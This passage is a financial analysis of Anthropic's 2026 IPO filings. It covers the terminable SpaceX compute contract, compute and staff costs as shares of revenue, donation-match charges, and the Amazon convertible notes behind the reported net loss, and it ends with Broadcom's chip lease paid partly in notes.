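The best-known flexible contract is with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the Colossus and Colossus II computing clusters. According to an article from inter.capital, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) noted in June that the contract first came to light in SpaceX's IPO filing, not Anthropic's. In October, *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that the 90-day notice also appears in Anthropic's registration statement. The two companies have since extended the relationship, and Deutscher puts the computing deals with SpaceX at more than $100 billion.

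The contract is long-term, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice today, it would owe about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, instead of the full $45 billion. If SpaceX gave notice, it could take its machines back after 90 days, while Anthropic usually needs 12 to 18 months to arrange a replacement.

It is unclear whether the $5.0 billion includes the contract, because Anthropic names no suppliers when it explains that figure. Three months of the contract at $1.25 billion a month would be three quarters of the total. Dina reports that TechCrunch instead linked the weaker margins to deals with smaller cloud providers such as Britain's Nscale.

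Anthropic's compute expenses suggest that the SpaceX contract counts as short-term. Without the $5.0 billion, compute expense in the quarter was $4.9 billion. If that included a full $3.75 billion for SpaceX, only $1.1 billion would remain for Amazon, Google and every other long-term supplier. Yet Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on compute in the first quarter, before it started renting from SpaceX. Spending with the other suppliers would therefore have fallen by two thirds while revenue more than tripled. That is possible only if much of the first-quarter compute was also short-term, or if Anthropic paid SpaceX much less than the full rate over the summer.

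The $895.4 billion total in commitments is weaker evidence on the other side. AdValorem reports that about $213.8 billion of it comes from arrangements that are conditional or can still be terminated. Anthropic evidently counts contracts as future commitments even when they can be terminated, so a termination right might not make a contract "short-term" either. But Anthropic could count the later years of the SpaceX contract in the total and still describe this quarter's rent as short-term compute.

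If the SpaceX contract is included in the $5.0 billion, then smaller cloud providers supplied at most about $1.25 billion of the short-term compute, and TechCrunch's explanation accounts for only a small part of the cost. Anthropic could then also drop most of its short-term compute by ending that one contract, once it had enough capacity elsewhere.

### Training models and serving customers

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year went to research and development. Anthropic estimates that less than a third went to answering customers' requests. That is less than $3.0 billion, or less than 18 cents per dollar of revenue. After this cost and about 8 cents per dollar for sales partners, Anthropic had roughly three quarters of its revenue left to pay for everything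 else.

That looks better than the gross margin of roughly 50% that Futurum Group cited in June from projections for investors. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a service, and companies have some freedom to decide which costs count as direct. The projections may also be based on earlier months, when Anthropic had less revenue per machine. Sacra warns against calculating gross margin from total compute expense, which also includes research.

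Anthropic's split for the first half gives only a rough idea of where the additional compute went in the third quarter. If serving customers still cost no more than 18 cents per dollar of revenue, the total was at most about $3.1 billion. That would leave at least $6.8 billion for research and other uses, more than in the whole first half of the year. If customers had used all of the additional compute, the cost of serving them would have roughly tripled, from at most $2.1 billion in the second quarter to $6.4 billion, while revenue rose by 47%. The price of short-term capacity probably raised the cost per request, but probably not enough to triple the total, so much of the additional compute must have gone into developing models.

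Anthropic could probably have served all of its third-quarter customers with the machines it already had in the second quarter if it had moved some of them from research. Instead, it rented expensive capacity to serve those customers without cutting research, so the operating loss was partly the result of a decision to invest. That may well have been the right choice, because Anthropic earns more than 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old, and delaying a model means losing sales a few months later.

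If Anthropic stopped spending on future models, it would look very profitable for a while, as an oil company would if it stopped drilling. But Anthropic can't stop for long. If competitors release better models and customers switch within weeks, much of the research expense is a cost of keeping existing revenue. This weakens the case an investor could make that Claude is very profitable and that Anthropic chooses to spend the profits on future models.

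### Compute as a share of revenue

The longer record is much better than the last quarter. The table shows compute expense as a share of revenue, with dollar amounts in millions and derived figures again marked †. For early 2025, it uses Parekh's (2026) calculation in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar it earned. The total for 2025 comes from TradeIdea, and the total for the first half of 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

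| Period | Revenue | Compute | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 376 | about 940† | 251% |
| Full year 2025 | 4,585 | about 7,300 | 159%† |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | about 3,400† | 72%† |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | about 5,550† | 48% |
| First half of 2026 | 16,286 | 8,945 | 55%† |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 9,863 | 58% |

The share rose by ten points in three months, to 58%. The deterioration looks minor when the third quarter is compared with the first half, because the first half's 55% combines a weak quarter with a strong one.

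Lower prices for customers explain about two of those points. With the same usage but without the $600 million of price reductions and discounts, compute would have been 56% of revenue. At a 25% premium, the $1.0 billion in extra costs for short-term capacity explains about six points. The rest would come from using more compute per dollar of revenue, most likely for research.

TechCrunch thought the decline in margins was more likely a blip than a lasting problem, according to Dina. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. If Anthropic had already replaced all of the short-term capacity, compute would have been 48% of third-quarter revenue assuming a 50% premium for that capacity, the same share as in the second quarter, or 52% assuming a 25% premium.

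This would lower the price of each machine, but Anthropic is also adding many more machines, so compute expense will fall as a share of revenue only if sales keep up. Sales did keep up in the first half of the year, because revenue grew faster than anyone could install hardware. If sales are flat when the new data centres open, Anthropic could pay less per machine and still spend a larger share of its revenue on compute. It would also no longer have the option of giving 90 days' notice. TechCrunch's view is reasonable on the price of compute, but the rest of it depends on demand.

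### Adjusted operating income

Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, was $2,463 million, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. Anthropic attributes the decline mainly to short-term compute. The margin was 10% for the first half of 2026 and minus 159% for the first half of 2025, according to Parekh.

Compute rose by ten percentage points as a share of revenue, but the margin fell by only about four points because Anthropic's other costs grew more slowly than sales. Measured in the same adjusted way, those costs fell from about 33% of revenue to 27%. Investors hope to see this in a growing company, but the rise in compute spending more than offset it.

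There is a good case for leaving out the donation charge. It doesn't use cash, it has nothing to do with the cost of running Claude, and it can vary greatly from quarter to quarter. Including it makes the third quarter look much worse than the second for reasons that do little to predict the fourth. Anthropic also deserves some credit for keeping in the cost of short-term compute, part of which it could have labeled temporary and removed to flatter its results.

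The case for excluding share-based pay is much weaker because it recurs every quarter. It made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion personnel expense in the third quarter, so the adjusted measure includes only about $0.6 billion of that expense, less than any competitor would have to pay to hire the people who build Anthropic's models.

A more useful measure would exclude the donation charge but still count share-based pay as an expense. On that basis, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or a little over 8% of revenue. In the second quarter, the adjustments for both items totaled only about $1.2 billion. Share-based pay probably accounted for nearly all of that, since it was $1.1 billion in the third quarter, after some awards had finished vesting. If so, donation charges were small in the second quarter, and the comparable margin was also a little over 8%.

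By this measure, Anthropic's profitability hardly changed between the two quarters. The adjusted margin fell and the operating result moved into loss, but neither isolates the ordinary costs of the business. The margin held at 8% because other expenses fell as compute costs rose by ten points of revenue. Share-based pay fell from roughly 11% of revenue to 6%, which offset a little under half of that increase, and Anthropic's remaining costs fell from about 33% to 27%, which offset the rest. If compute stays this expensive, the margin will last only if Anthropic keeps share-based pay and those remaining costs at their lower shares of revenue.

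## Staff costs of more than $100,000 per person per month

Anthropic's personnel expense in the third quarter was $1,711 million, about a sixth of what it spent on compute. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September. Dividing the expense by the number of employees, and then by three months, gives a figure that made headlines in early November:

$1,711 million ÷ 5,300 ÷ 3 = about $107,600

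Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates a cost of $106,920 per person per month from the rounded quarterly total of $1.7 billion. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, calls the cost "wages", but most of it is stock. Stock-based pay was $1.1 billion, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report on the amended filing. The rest is salaries, bonuses, benefits and employer payroll taxes.

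| | Third quarter | Per employee per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock-based pay | about $1.1 billion | about $69,000 |
| Salary, bonus, benefits and payroll tax | about $0.6 billion | about $38,000 |
| Total | about $1.7 billion | about $107,000 |

The $38,000 figure is slightly too low because of rounding. Stock-based pay and donation charges together came to $3,030 million. If the donation charge rounds to $2.0 billion and stock-based pay to $1.1 billion, stock-based pay must have been between $1,050 million and $1,080 million. The other personnel costs then come to about $41,000 per employee per month, or nearly $500,000 a year.

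Even that is more than the average employee takes home, because it includes health insurance and the employer's payroll tax, and employees pay income tax on their salaries and bonuses. A small number of very highly paid researchers could also raise the average well above what a typical employee earns.

However, dividing the whole quarter's cost by 5,300 understates the cost per person, because Anthropic employed fewer people in July than at the end of September. IT之家 reports that the workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, which is about 8% a month if growth was steady. At that rate, Anthropic would have had about 4,200 employees at the end of June and an average of about 4,700 during the quarter. The cost per employee would then be about $120,000 a month.

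### How stock becomes an expense

Technology companies usually pay staff partly in share units or options. A share unit is a promise of one share if the employee stays for a set time, and an option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. The employee earns, or "vests", the award in stages, often over four years. Under US accounting rules, the company estimates the award's value on the day it grants it and spreads that amount over the vesting period. It values a share unit at the value of one share, and an option with a pricing model based on the share's value and volatility, the fixed price and the time left to use the option.

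The company doesn't normally update the estimate when its shares rise. Suppose an engineer received 48,000 share units when a share was worth $10, vesting evenly over 48 months. The award cost $480,000 on paper, so the company records $10,000 a month. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the 1,000 shares that vest each month are worth $83,000, but the monthly expense is still $10,000. (The grant is invented.)

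Anthropic's valuation rose steeply in 2026, so its $1.1 billion expense probably understates the current value of the shares that employees earned during the quarter. An employee who joined early may have gained far more than $69,000 a month in stock, while the expense recorded for a recent hire is closer to the stock's real value. Employees could not spend these gains in September, however. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), and the price may be very different by then.

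Some private companies grant stock units that vest only if the company also goes public. They record no expense for those units until the listing, then record a large amount at once. Anthropic was already recording about $1.1 billion a quarter in expense for its stock awards before it listed, so at least some of them don't have this condition. If others do, personnel expense will be much higher in the fourth quarter.

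### From twice revenue to a tenth

IT之家 reports that Anthropic's personnel costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 and about 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The share fell throughout those nine months. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars, with derived figures marked †.

| Period | Personnel expense | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2026 | 1,295† | 27%† |
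| Q2 2026 | 1,857 | 16%† |
| Q3 2026 | 1,711 | 10%† |
| Nine months of 2026 | 4,863† | 15% |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives a half-year total of $3,152 million, and the first-quarter figure is that total minus the second quarter. IT之家 puts the nine-month total at $4.8 billion, but the exact sum is closer to $4.9 billion.

Staff costs averaged $1,576 million a quarter in the first half, less than in the third quarter. They peaked in the second quarter, probably because of stock awards. Hiring at 8% a month would have raised costs from the first quarter's level to only about $1,630 million in the second, more than $200 million below the actual figure. Costs fell in the third quarter, after some option awards had finished vesting.

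Personnel expense fell as a share of revenue mostly because revenue grew so fast. Between the first and third quarters, personnel expense rose by 32% and revenue by 258%. Anthropic has also moved some of its work from people to machines, so part of the cost of that work now appears under compute. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites the October filing's figures for Anthropic's own use of Claude. The monthly value of that use, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. In April it exceeded monthly personnel expense excluding stock for the first time.

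That expense was about $0.2 billion a month in the third quarter, so if April was similar, Anthropic was already using over $0.2 billion of Claude a month at list prices. Neely points out that this value is notional, because Anthropic doesn't pay retail prices for its own model. The real cost was certainly lower, but it was still a cost of getting work done, and measuring Anthropic's efficiency by payroll alone leaves it out.

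### Revenue per employee

The reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee covers the twelve months to 30 September:

$35,282 million ÷ 5,300 = about $6.66 million

The revenue-per-employee figure is correct, but it divides a year's revenue by the headcount on the last day. The workforce probably more than doubled during that year. If headcount grew steadily by 8% a month, it averaged about 3,500, and revenue per employee was about $10 million. Dividing annualised third-quarter revenue by the September headcount gives $12.8 million per employee.

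IT之家 gives estimated annual revenue per employee of $3.2 million for Meta and $2.5 million for Google. Meta's figure and its workforce of about 67,000 imply annual revenue of about $214 billion. The headcount problem affects large companies with fairly stable workforces less than it affects Anthropic, so Anthropic's lead on this measure is larger than the published figures suggest.

Anthropic compares much less favourably once compute is included. It spent 57% of its revenue on compute in the first nine months of 2026, leaving $14.4 billion, or $2.7 million per employee ($3.6 million at an annual rate). Meta and Google pay for data centres too, so their figures would also fall, but probably by a smaller proportion, since showing an advertisement takes far less computing than having an agent write software. Counting only Anthropic's own share of sales made through Amazon and Google would also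 lower the $6.66 million to about $6.1 million, if those two companies still keep the same proportion as in 2025.

High revenue per employee therefore isn't good evidence that Anthropic's staff are two or three times as productive as Google's. Anthropic argues in the filing, as quoted by IT之家, that the density of talent matters more than the amount. That may be true, but a company that sells the output of rented machines would have high revenue per employee either way.

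### Matching employees' donations

Anthropic lets employees pledge some of their shares to charity and adds shares of its own. Its older job advertisements offered three shares for each share an employee donated, for up to half of the employee's stock grant. Later advertisements offered one share for each share donated, for up to a quarter of the grant.

*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that fits this mixture of terms. TechCrunch put employee pledges at $23 billion and the company's matches at $53 billion, or about $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If those were the only two offers, about two thirds of the pledged shares would be under the older, more generous one.

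The donation match caused a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter and was one of the two main reasons Anthropic gave for its operating loss. None of the charge is in the $1.7 billion personnel expense, which has no entry for donations. Adding the two would give about $233,000 per employee per month, but over half of that would be money for charities.

Anthropic pays the match in shares, so the charge is non-cash and existing shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg pointed this out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* when Anthropic showed the expense to prospective investors. At the offer price, $2.0 billion is about 24 million shares, or less than 0.2% of those outstanding after the IPO, and the full $53 billion would be about 5%.

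It is less clear why so much of the cost fell in one quarter. A company generally records a promise of this kind as an expense when it can no longer avoid keeping it, and the amount depends on the value of the shares. Employees may have made many pledges final before the listing, or pledged shares may have vested at a much higher valuation. The first explanation fits the timing better, because donation charges seem to have been small in the second quarter, and gradual vesting would have spread the cost more evenly even with a rising share price. The programme's rules would help to settle this, and the contracts attached to Anthropic's October filing include a document on donation matching (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

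More charges are likely. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the final prospectus includes shares for already vested matches in its count of shares Anthropic may still issue. Issuing those shares needn't cause a second expense if Anthropic has already recorded one. But the third-quarter charge is only about 4% of TechCrunch's estimate for all matches. Anthropic may have recorded some of the others in earlier years, when its shares were worth much less, and some pledges may never lead to a donation. Even if Anthropic still has to record only a quarter of the estimated total, that would be about $13 billion, several times its largest quarterly operating profit so far.

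### The Public Benefit Fund

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is separate from the matching programme. Anthropic announced it on 18 October, after the third quarter had ended, so it can't have contributed to the $2.0 billion charge. Cape Fear Advisors report that the fund received 846,840,960 shares, worth $70.3 billion at the offer price. TechCrunch's estimate of $80 billion is based on a price of around $95 a share.

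The stake is 5% of about 16.9 billion shares, a count that must include shares Anthropic hasn't issued yet. The board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base level, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). As of October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money.

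Faisal writes that Anthropic compares the fund to OpenAI's foundation. That foundation is a separate nonprofit, while Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes Anthropic's fund as a new entity within the company. The fund's Class N shares carry no votes, but according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they generally become voting shares when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated outsider.

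The fund's place inside the company also explains why a gift of $70 billion hasn't produced a $70 billion loss. A wholly owned subsidiary holds the shares, so they are legally outstanding but don't count as outstanding in the accounts. Anthropic will probably have to record an expense when the fund gives shares or money to others, and those expenses could eventually be much larger than the matching charges.

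Pollard reports that the seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Those shares already belong to the founders, so donating them costs other shareholders nothing unless Anthropic matches the gifts.

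## The $23.3 billion net loss and the convertible notes

Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.291 billion, about 41 times its operating loss of $567 million. For the first nine months of 2026, the net loss was $104.0 billion, more than three times revenue. AP attributes $94 billion of that to "an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements". The adjustment is the increase in value of those agreements, which are mainly convertible notes that Amazon bought from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025.

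The table breaks down the net loss in millions of dollars. The nine-month charge for the notes comes from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and the first-half charge comes from *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (EconoTimes, 2026). A dagger (†) marks a derived figure.

| Period | Operating loss | Fair-value charge | Everything else | Net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
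| First half of 2026 | 693 | about 72,400 | about 7,700† | 80,748 |
| Q3 2026 | 567 | 21,936 | 788† | 23,291 |
| Nine months of 2026 | 1,260 | about 94,300 | about 8,500† | 104,039 |

*Everyone Sees Anthropic’s $104B Loss* (Sirois, 2026) reports that Anthropic's accumulated deficit, the sum of all its past losses, grew from $52,154 million at the end of 2025 to $156,193 million on 30 September. This $104,039 million increase on the balance sheet confirms the nine-month total.

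Sirois also writes that $22,328 million of the third-quarter loss was recorded below the operating line. The net loss exceeds the operating loss by $22,724 million. The $396 million difference between these figures is probably income tax, which companies list separately, and that would explain about half of the $788 million in the table. The $7.7 billion for the first half is harder to explain. Amazon's remaining notes have a principal of $6.2 billion, and even at 10% a year, six months' interest would be only about $0.3 billion.

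Anthropic has taken charges like these before. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), citing the leaked prospectus, reported that $34 billion of the company's $42 billion net loss for 2025 was an accounting charge.

### How a loan becomes a loss

Suppose a start-up borrows $100 through a convertible note that the lender can swap for 10 shares. While a share is worth $10, the 10 shares are worth the same as the debt, and the company lists a liability of $100.

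A year later a share is worth $25. The lender would now take the shares, which are worth $250, so the company raises its liability by $150 to $250. It has gained no matching asset, so it records a $150 loss, although it still has the $100 in the bank.

When the lender converts the note, the company issues 10 shares, the $250 liability disappears, and shareholders' equity (assets minus liabilities) rises by $250. After subtracting the earlier loss of $150, the note has added $100 to equity, which equals the cash the lender paid. The loss stays in the company's past results, but conversion restores the equity that the loss removed.

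Many companies avoid such losses because US accounting rules let them carry an ordinary convertible bond at roughly the amount they borrowed. Anthropic instead carries its notes at fair value. Carrying them at the amount borrowed would have kept nearly all of the $94 billion out of its results, but its balance sheet would have listed about $6 billion for a claim worth more than $130 billion.

### Amazon's 1.84 billion shares

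Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding on 30 September. Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's accounts, report that Amazon had invested $8.0 billion in notes from 2023 to 2025. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) dates the whole $8 billion to the fourth quarter of 2025, but that is probably the running total by then, since Fortune (2026) also describes instalments that began in 2023.

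Amazon has since converted some of the notes into nonvoting preferred stock. The remaining $6.2 billion of principal converts into 1,840,444,962 Class N shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors, who take the terms from the final prospectus. These have the same economic rights as Class A shares. The conversion price is therefore:

$6.2 billion ÷ 1.84 billion shares = about $3.37 a share

When a share is worth far more than $3.37, the right to repayment hardly matters, and the notes are worth about as much as the shares. Because the number of shares is fixed, each $1 on the share price adds about $1.84 billion to Anthropic's liability and the same amount to its loss. If the whole third-quarter charge came from Amazon's notes, it corresponds to a rise of about $12 a share:

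$21,936 million ÷ 1,840 million shares = $11.92

The first-half charge was more than three times as large because investors' valuation of Anthropic jumped from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in the funding round of May and June. If the valuation had risen less, the same notes would have led to a much smaller reported loss.

### One contract, two valuations

On 30 September Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. The $15.7 billion difference is nearly as large as Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. If Anthropic had used Amazon's figure, its third-quarter net loss would have been about $39.0 billion instead of $23.3 billion.

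Cape Fear Advisors expect some gap, because the fair value of a liability depends partly on the borrower's credit, but they call the size of this one unexplained. Credit is a weak explanation because it mainly affects the value of a promise of repayment, and Anthropic has promised to repay only $6.2 billion. Even valuing that promise at zero would account for less than half of the gap.

Earlier valuations are a better clue. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars, with the value per share in brackets. Amazon's March figure comes from Fortune, and its June figure comes from the investment app INDmoney. Anthropic's June figure is its September figure minus the third-quarter charge.

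| Date | Amazon's valuation | Anthropic's valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March 2026 | 42.2 ($22.93†) | – |
| 30 June 2026 | 97.9 ($53.19†) | about 108.6† ($58.99†) |
| 30 September 2026 | 146.2 ($79.44) | 130.5 ($70.91) |

The per-share figures for March and June assume that the notes already converted into the same number of shares, adjusted for the ten-for-one split in September. This is a safe assumption for June because the value of Amazon's preferred stock hardly changed during the third quarter, and it would have grown if Amazon had converted more notes.

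Anthropic's estimate was higher than Amazon's in June and lower in September. In June it was almost the same as the $58.90 a share that investors had just paid in the funding round. Amazon's was about 10% below that price, which fits INDmoney's report that Amazon adjusts for the rights attached to the securities and for the difficulty of selling them. Over the next three months Amazon raised its valuation by $48.3 billion and Anthropic raised its own by $21.9 billion. Amazon's inputs include "anticipated securities offerings", so by September it had probably given a lot of weight to the coming IPO, while Anthropic seems to have given it less.

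The two companies also had different incentives. Anthropic counts every increase in the notes' value as a loss, so a cautious estimate reduced the loss it had to report just before the listing. Amazon records its gains on the notes in other comprehensive income, which does not count towards profit. According to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), Amazon's third-quarter net income fell by 2.4% to $20.69 billion, although the notes had gained more than twice that amount. Amazon attributed the fall to a comparison with the third quarter of 2025, when gains of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investment did count towards profit.

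This gave Anthropic a motive to estimate low, but there is little sign that its estimate was unreasonable. The estimate, $70.91 a share, was just inside the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic set for the offering and still listed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. At the final price of $83, the notes were worth about $152.8 billion, more than either company had estimated. Amazon's estimate was closer, but a price set in mid-November is only a rough guide to a share's value seven weeks earlier.

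### Why most of the notes are still outstanding

Convertible notes often turn into shares when a company lists, which ends the revaluations. Most of Amazon's notes didn't convert, because its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12%. Amazon could have waived the cap but, according to the prospectus, "has elected not to". At the offering, 16% of the notes converted into 292,768,653 shares. The other 84%, convertible into 1,547,676,309 shares, became "rollover notes", which stay on Anthropic's books as a liability.

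After the offering Amazon owned 14.6% of the shares outstanding, which looks like a breach of the cap. The 12% probably refers to a wider count that includes some shares Anthropic has yet to issue. If the conversion used up all the room under the cap, that count was about 16.1 billion shares, compared with 13.2 billion outstanding:

1,936 million shares held by Amazon ÷ 0.12 = about 16.1 billion

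Without the cap, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company.

Rollover notes convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic makes room when it issues shares to others, but this is slow, because the share count would have to grow by more than 11 billion for all the remaining notes to convert this way. Amazon could make room much faster by selling shares it already owns. If it sold 100 million shares, it could convert notes into roughly 100 million new shares.

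Anthropic repays any notes still outstanding at maturity in cash. If it repays only the principal, Amazon would get about $5.2 billion for a claim on shares worth $128.5 billion at the offering price. Amazon would therefore have a strong reason to sell shares or waive the cap before maturity, and both companies' valuations imply that they expect the notes to convert.

Amazon also has some protection if the shares collapse. The rollover notes convert at the lowest of $3.37, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price. The number of shares Amazon would get is fixed at anything near the current price, but would increase if the offering price or the average fell below $3.37.

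### What the notes will do to later quarters

Anthropic valued the notes at $70.91 a share at the start of the fourth quarter and sold its stock at $83 halfway through. If the price were still $83 on 31 December, the notes would cause another charge of about $22.3 billion. About $3.5 billion of this relates to the notes that converted at the offering, so later price changes can't alter it. This assumes that Anthropic revalued those notes at $83 before they converted.

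The rest depends on the closing share price at the end of the quarter. Each $1 change in that price now changes the result by about $1.55 billion. A 10% move from $83 changes it by $12.8 billion, about 13 times Anthropic's best reported quarterly operating profit. At $60 a share, Anthropic would record a net gain of about $13 billion on the notes and could report its largest profit ever, even though investors would have lost more than a quarter of their money.

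Forecasts of earnings per share are therefore hard to use. Sirois reports that seven analysts expect $1.16 a share for the December quarter. Even with only half of the shares outstanding after the offering, that would be a profit of more than $7 billion, which is implausible from operations alone. The forecasts may include a gain on the notes, or the published average may combine different measures of earnings.

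The listing settles most of the argument over valuation. Until November, Anthropic and Amazon each had to estimate what a share was worth. Now both can start from a public market price, so their valuations of the notes should be much closer together.

### Derivative liabilities and SAFEs

The $21,936 million charge also covers derivative liabilities and SAFEs, EconoTimes reports. Under a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually at a price that depends on the next funding round. Unlike a loan, it normally bears no interest and has no repayment date.

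A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, here Anthropic's shares. It is a liability for Anthropic when the other party could use it to get shares for less than they are worth. Suppose Anthropic had given an investor the right to buy 10 million shares at $50 each. If the shares were worth $70, the investor could make $200 million by using that right, so Anthropic would carry a liability of at least that much. If the shares then rose to $80, the liability would grow by $100 million, and Anthropic would record the increase as a loss.

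Rights like this are often part of a larger financing agreement, and accounting rules can require a company to value them separately. Their value depends more on the purchase price than on the amount invested. Google's funding agreement included an option to invest $10 billion, but Google exercised it at the offering price, without a discount, so the option should have been worth little. According to INDmoney, Amazon may provide up to $15.0 billion more as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. That arrangement would create a derivative liability if it fixed the share price in advance.

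Outsiders can't calculate these liabilities contract by contract because, as Rijo found, Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the agreements it filed in October. The liabilities were probably small in the third quarter, because Anthropic attributes the charge primarily to the notes. Subtracting the first-half charge of $72.4 billion from the nine-month charge for the notes, $94.3 billion, also leaves $21.9 billion, the whole third-quarter amount.

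Derivative liabilities and SAFEs may have mattered more earlier in the year. If the $72.4 billion covers only the notes, they could account for part of the unexplained $7.7 billion in the first half. They could also grow again, because Broadcom has agreed to accept a different set of notes as payment for chip rent, and any right to shares in those notes would also need to be valued.

### Should investors ignore the loss?

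Sirois, who owns Anthropic shares and keeps buying more, thinks the headline loss is misleading. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic's operations generated $2.64 billion in cash in the third quarter, after using $511 million in the same quarter of 2025. PitchBook made a similar argument about the first half, when cash flow was also positive. Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) likewise separates the $72 billion charge from the cash costs of operations.

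Sirois also counts the rise in shareholders' equity as part of a financial cushion, but this argument is much weaker. Equity went from minus $127.6 billion on 30 June to plus $7.6 billion on 30 September. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in those months, so something other than its operations must have added about $158.5 billion. The most likely cause is a change in how Anthropic classifies its preferred stock, which US companies often have to report outside shareholders' equity. Such a change makes the balance sheet look stronger without bringing in any money. Anthropic's real cushion is the $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments.

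The German newspaper FAZ is more sceptical. Its article *Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet* ("Why Anthropic briskly calculates away an $80 billion loss") links such "spectacular" accounting entries to technology giants that finance one another. This suspicion is reasonable because, although the charge uses no cash, the claim behind it is real and the other shareholders bear its cost.

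At $83 a share, $6.2 billion would buy about 75 million shares, but Amazon's notes give it 1,840 million. The extra 1,766 million shares are worth roughly $147 billion and make up about 12% of the company, counting the rollover notes as converted. Other shareholders would own that 12% if Amazon had to pay today's price.

However, Anthropic agreed to the terms for those shares before 2026, when it needed money, its future was much less certain, and Amazon could have lost most of its investment. If Amazon had bought ordinary shares at $3.37 instead, it would own just as much of Anthropic today, and the accounts would show no loss. Early investors who did buy shares made similar gains, which aren't counted as losses for Anthropic. The rise in the share price that made the notes more valuable also made other shareholders' stakes more valuable.

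Sirois and PitchBook are therefore right to set the net loss aside when they judge the business, but the loss is a useful sign of shares the company has yet to issue. When the remaining notes convert, the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering will become about 14.8 billion, and every shareholder except Amazon will own about 10.5% less of the company. An investor can allow for this by adding those shares to the count or by subtracting the value of the notes from the value of the company, but doing both would count the notes twice.

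## Suppliers that lend to Anthropic or buy its shares

Amazon, whose convertible notes account for most of Anthropic's net loss, also rents computers to the company. Several other suppliers also finance Anthropic. Broadcom will accept notes in place of part of the rent Anthropic owes it. Google has agreed to provide up to $30 billion, which it can tie to revenue targets. Seven suppliers signed up to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the IPO. Critics call this circular financing because Anthropic can spend the money on the suppliers' products.

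### The Broadcom lease

Broadcom is a US chip designer that works with Google on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Google owns the architecture and the software, Broadcom turns the architecture into a design ready for manufacturing, and TSMC of Taiwan makes the chips. On 6 April Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027, and said it needed the capacity to serve "extraordinary demand" from customers.

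Under the lease, an Anthropic subsidiary rents chip systems from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that is $25.0 billion a year, or $6.26 billion a quarter, which is 37% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The actual payments may be less even, since the systems will probably arrive in stages.

Broadcom also depends heavily on the deal. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year's rent equals 39% of Broadcom's revenue. In the spring, analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $42 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027, more than a third of the $115 billion in AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for that financial year.

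### Notes in place of rent

Under an agreement effective 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes towards Anthropic's quarterly rent. Rijo, who reviewed the contracts attached to the October filing, found that Anthropic can only use the notes to cover rent and can never draw the money in cash. If Anthropic used the notes evenly over the five years, it would pay each quarter's $6.26 billion with about $4.16 billion in cash and $2.10 billion in notes.

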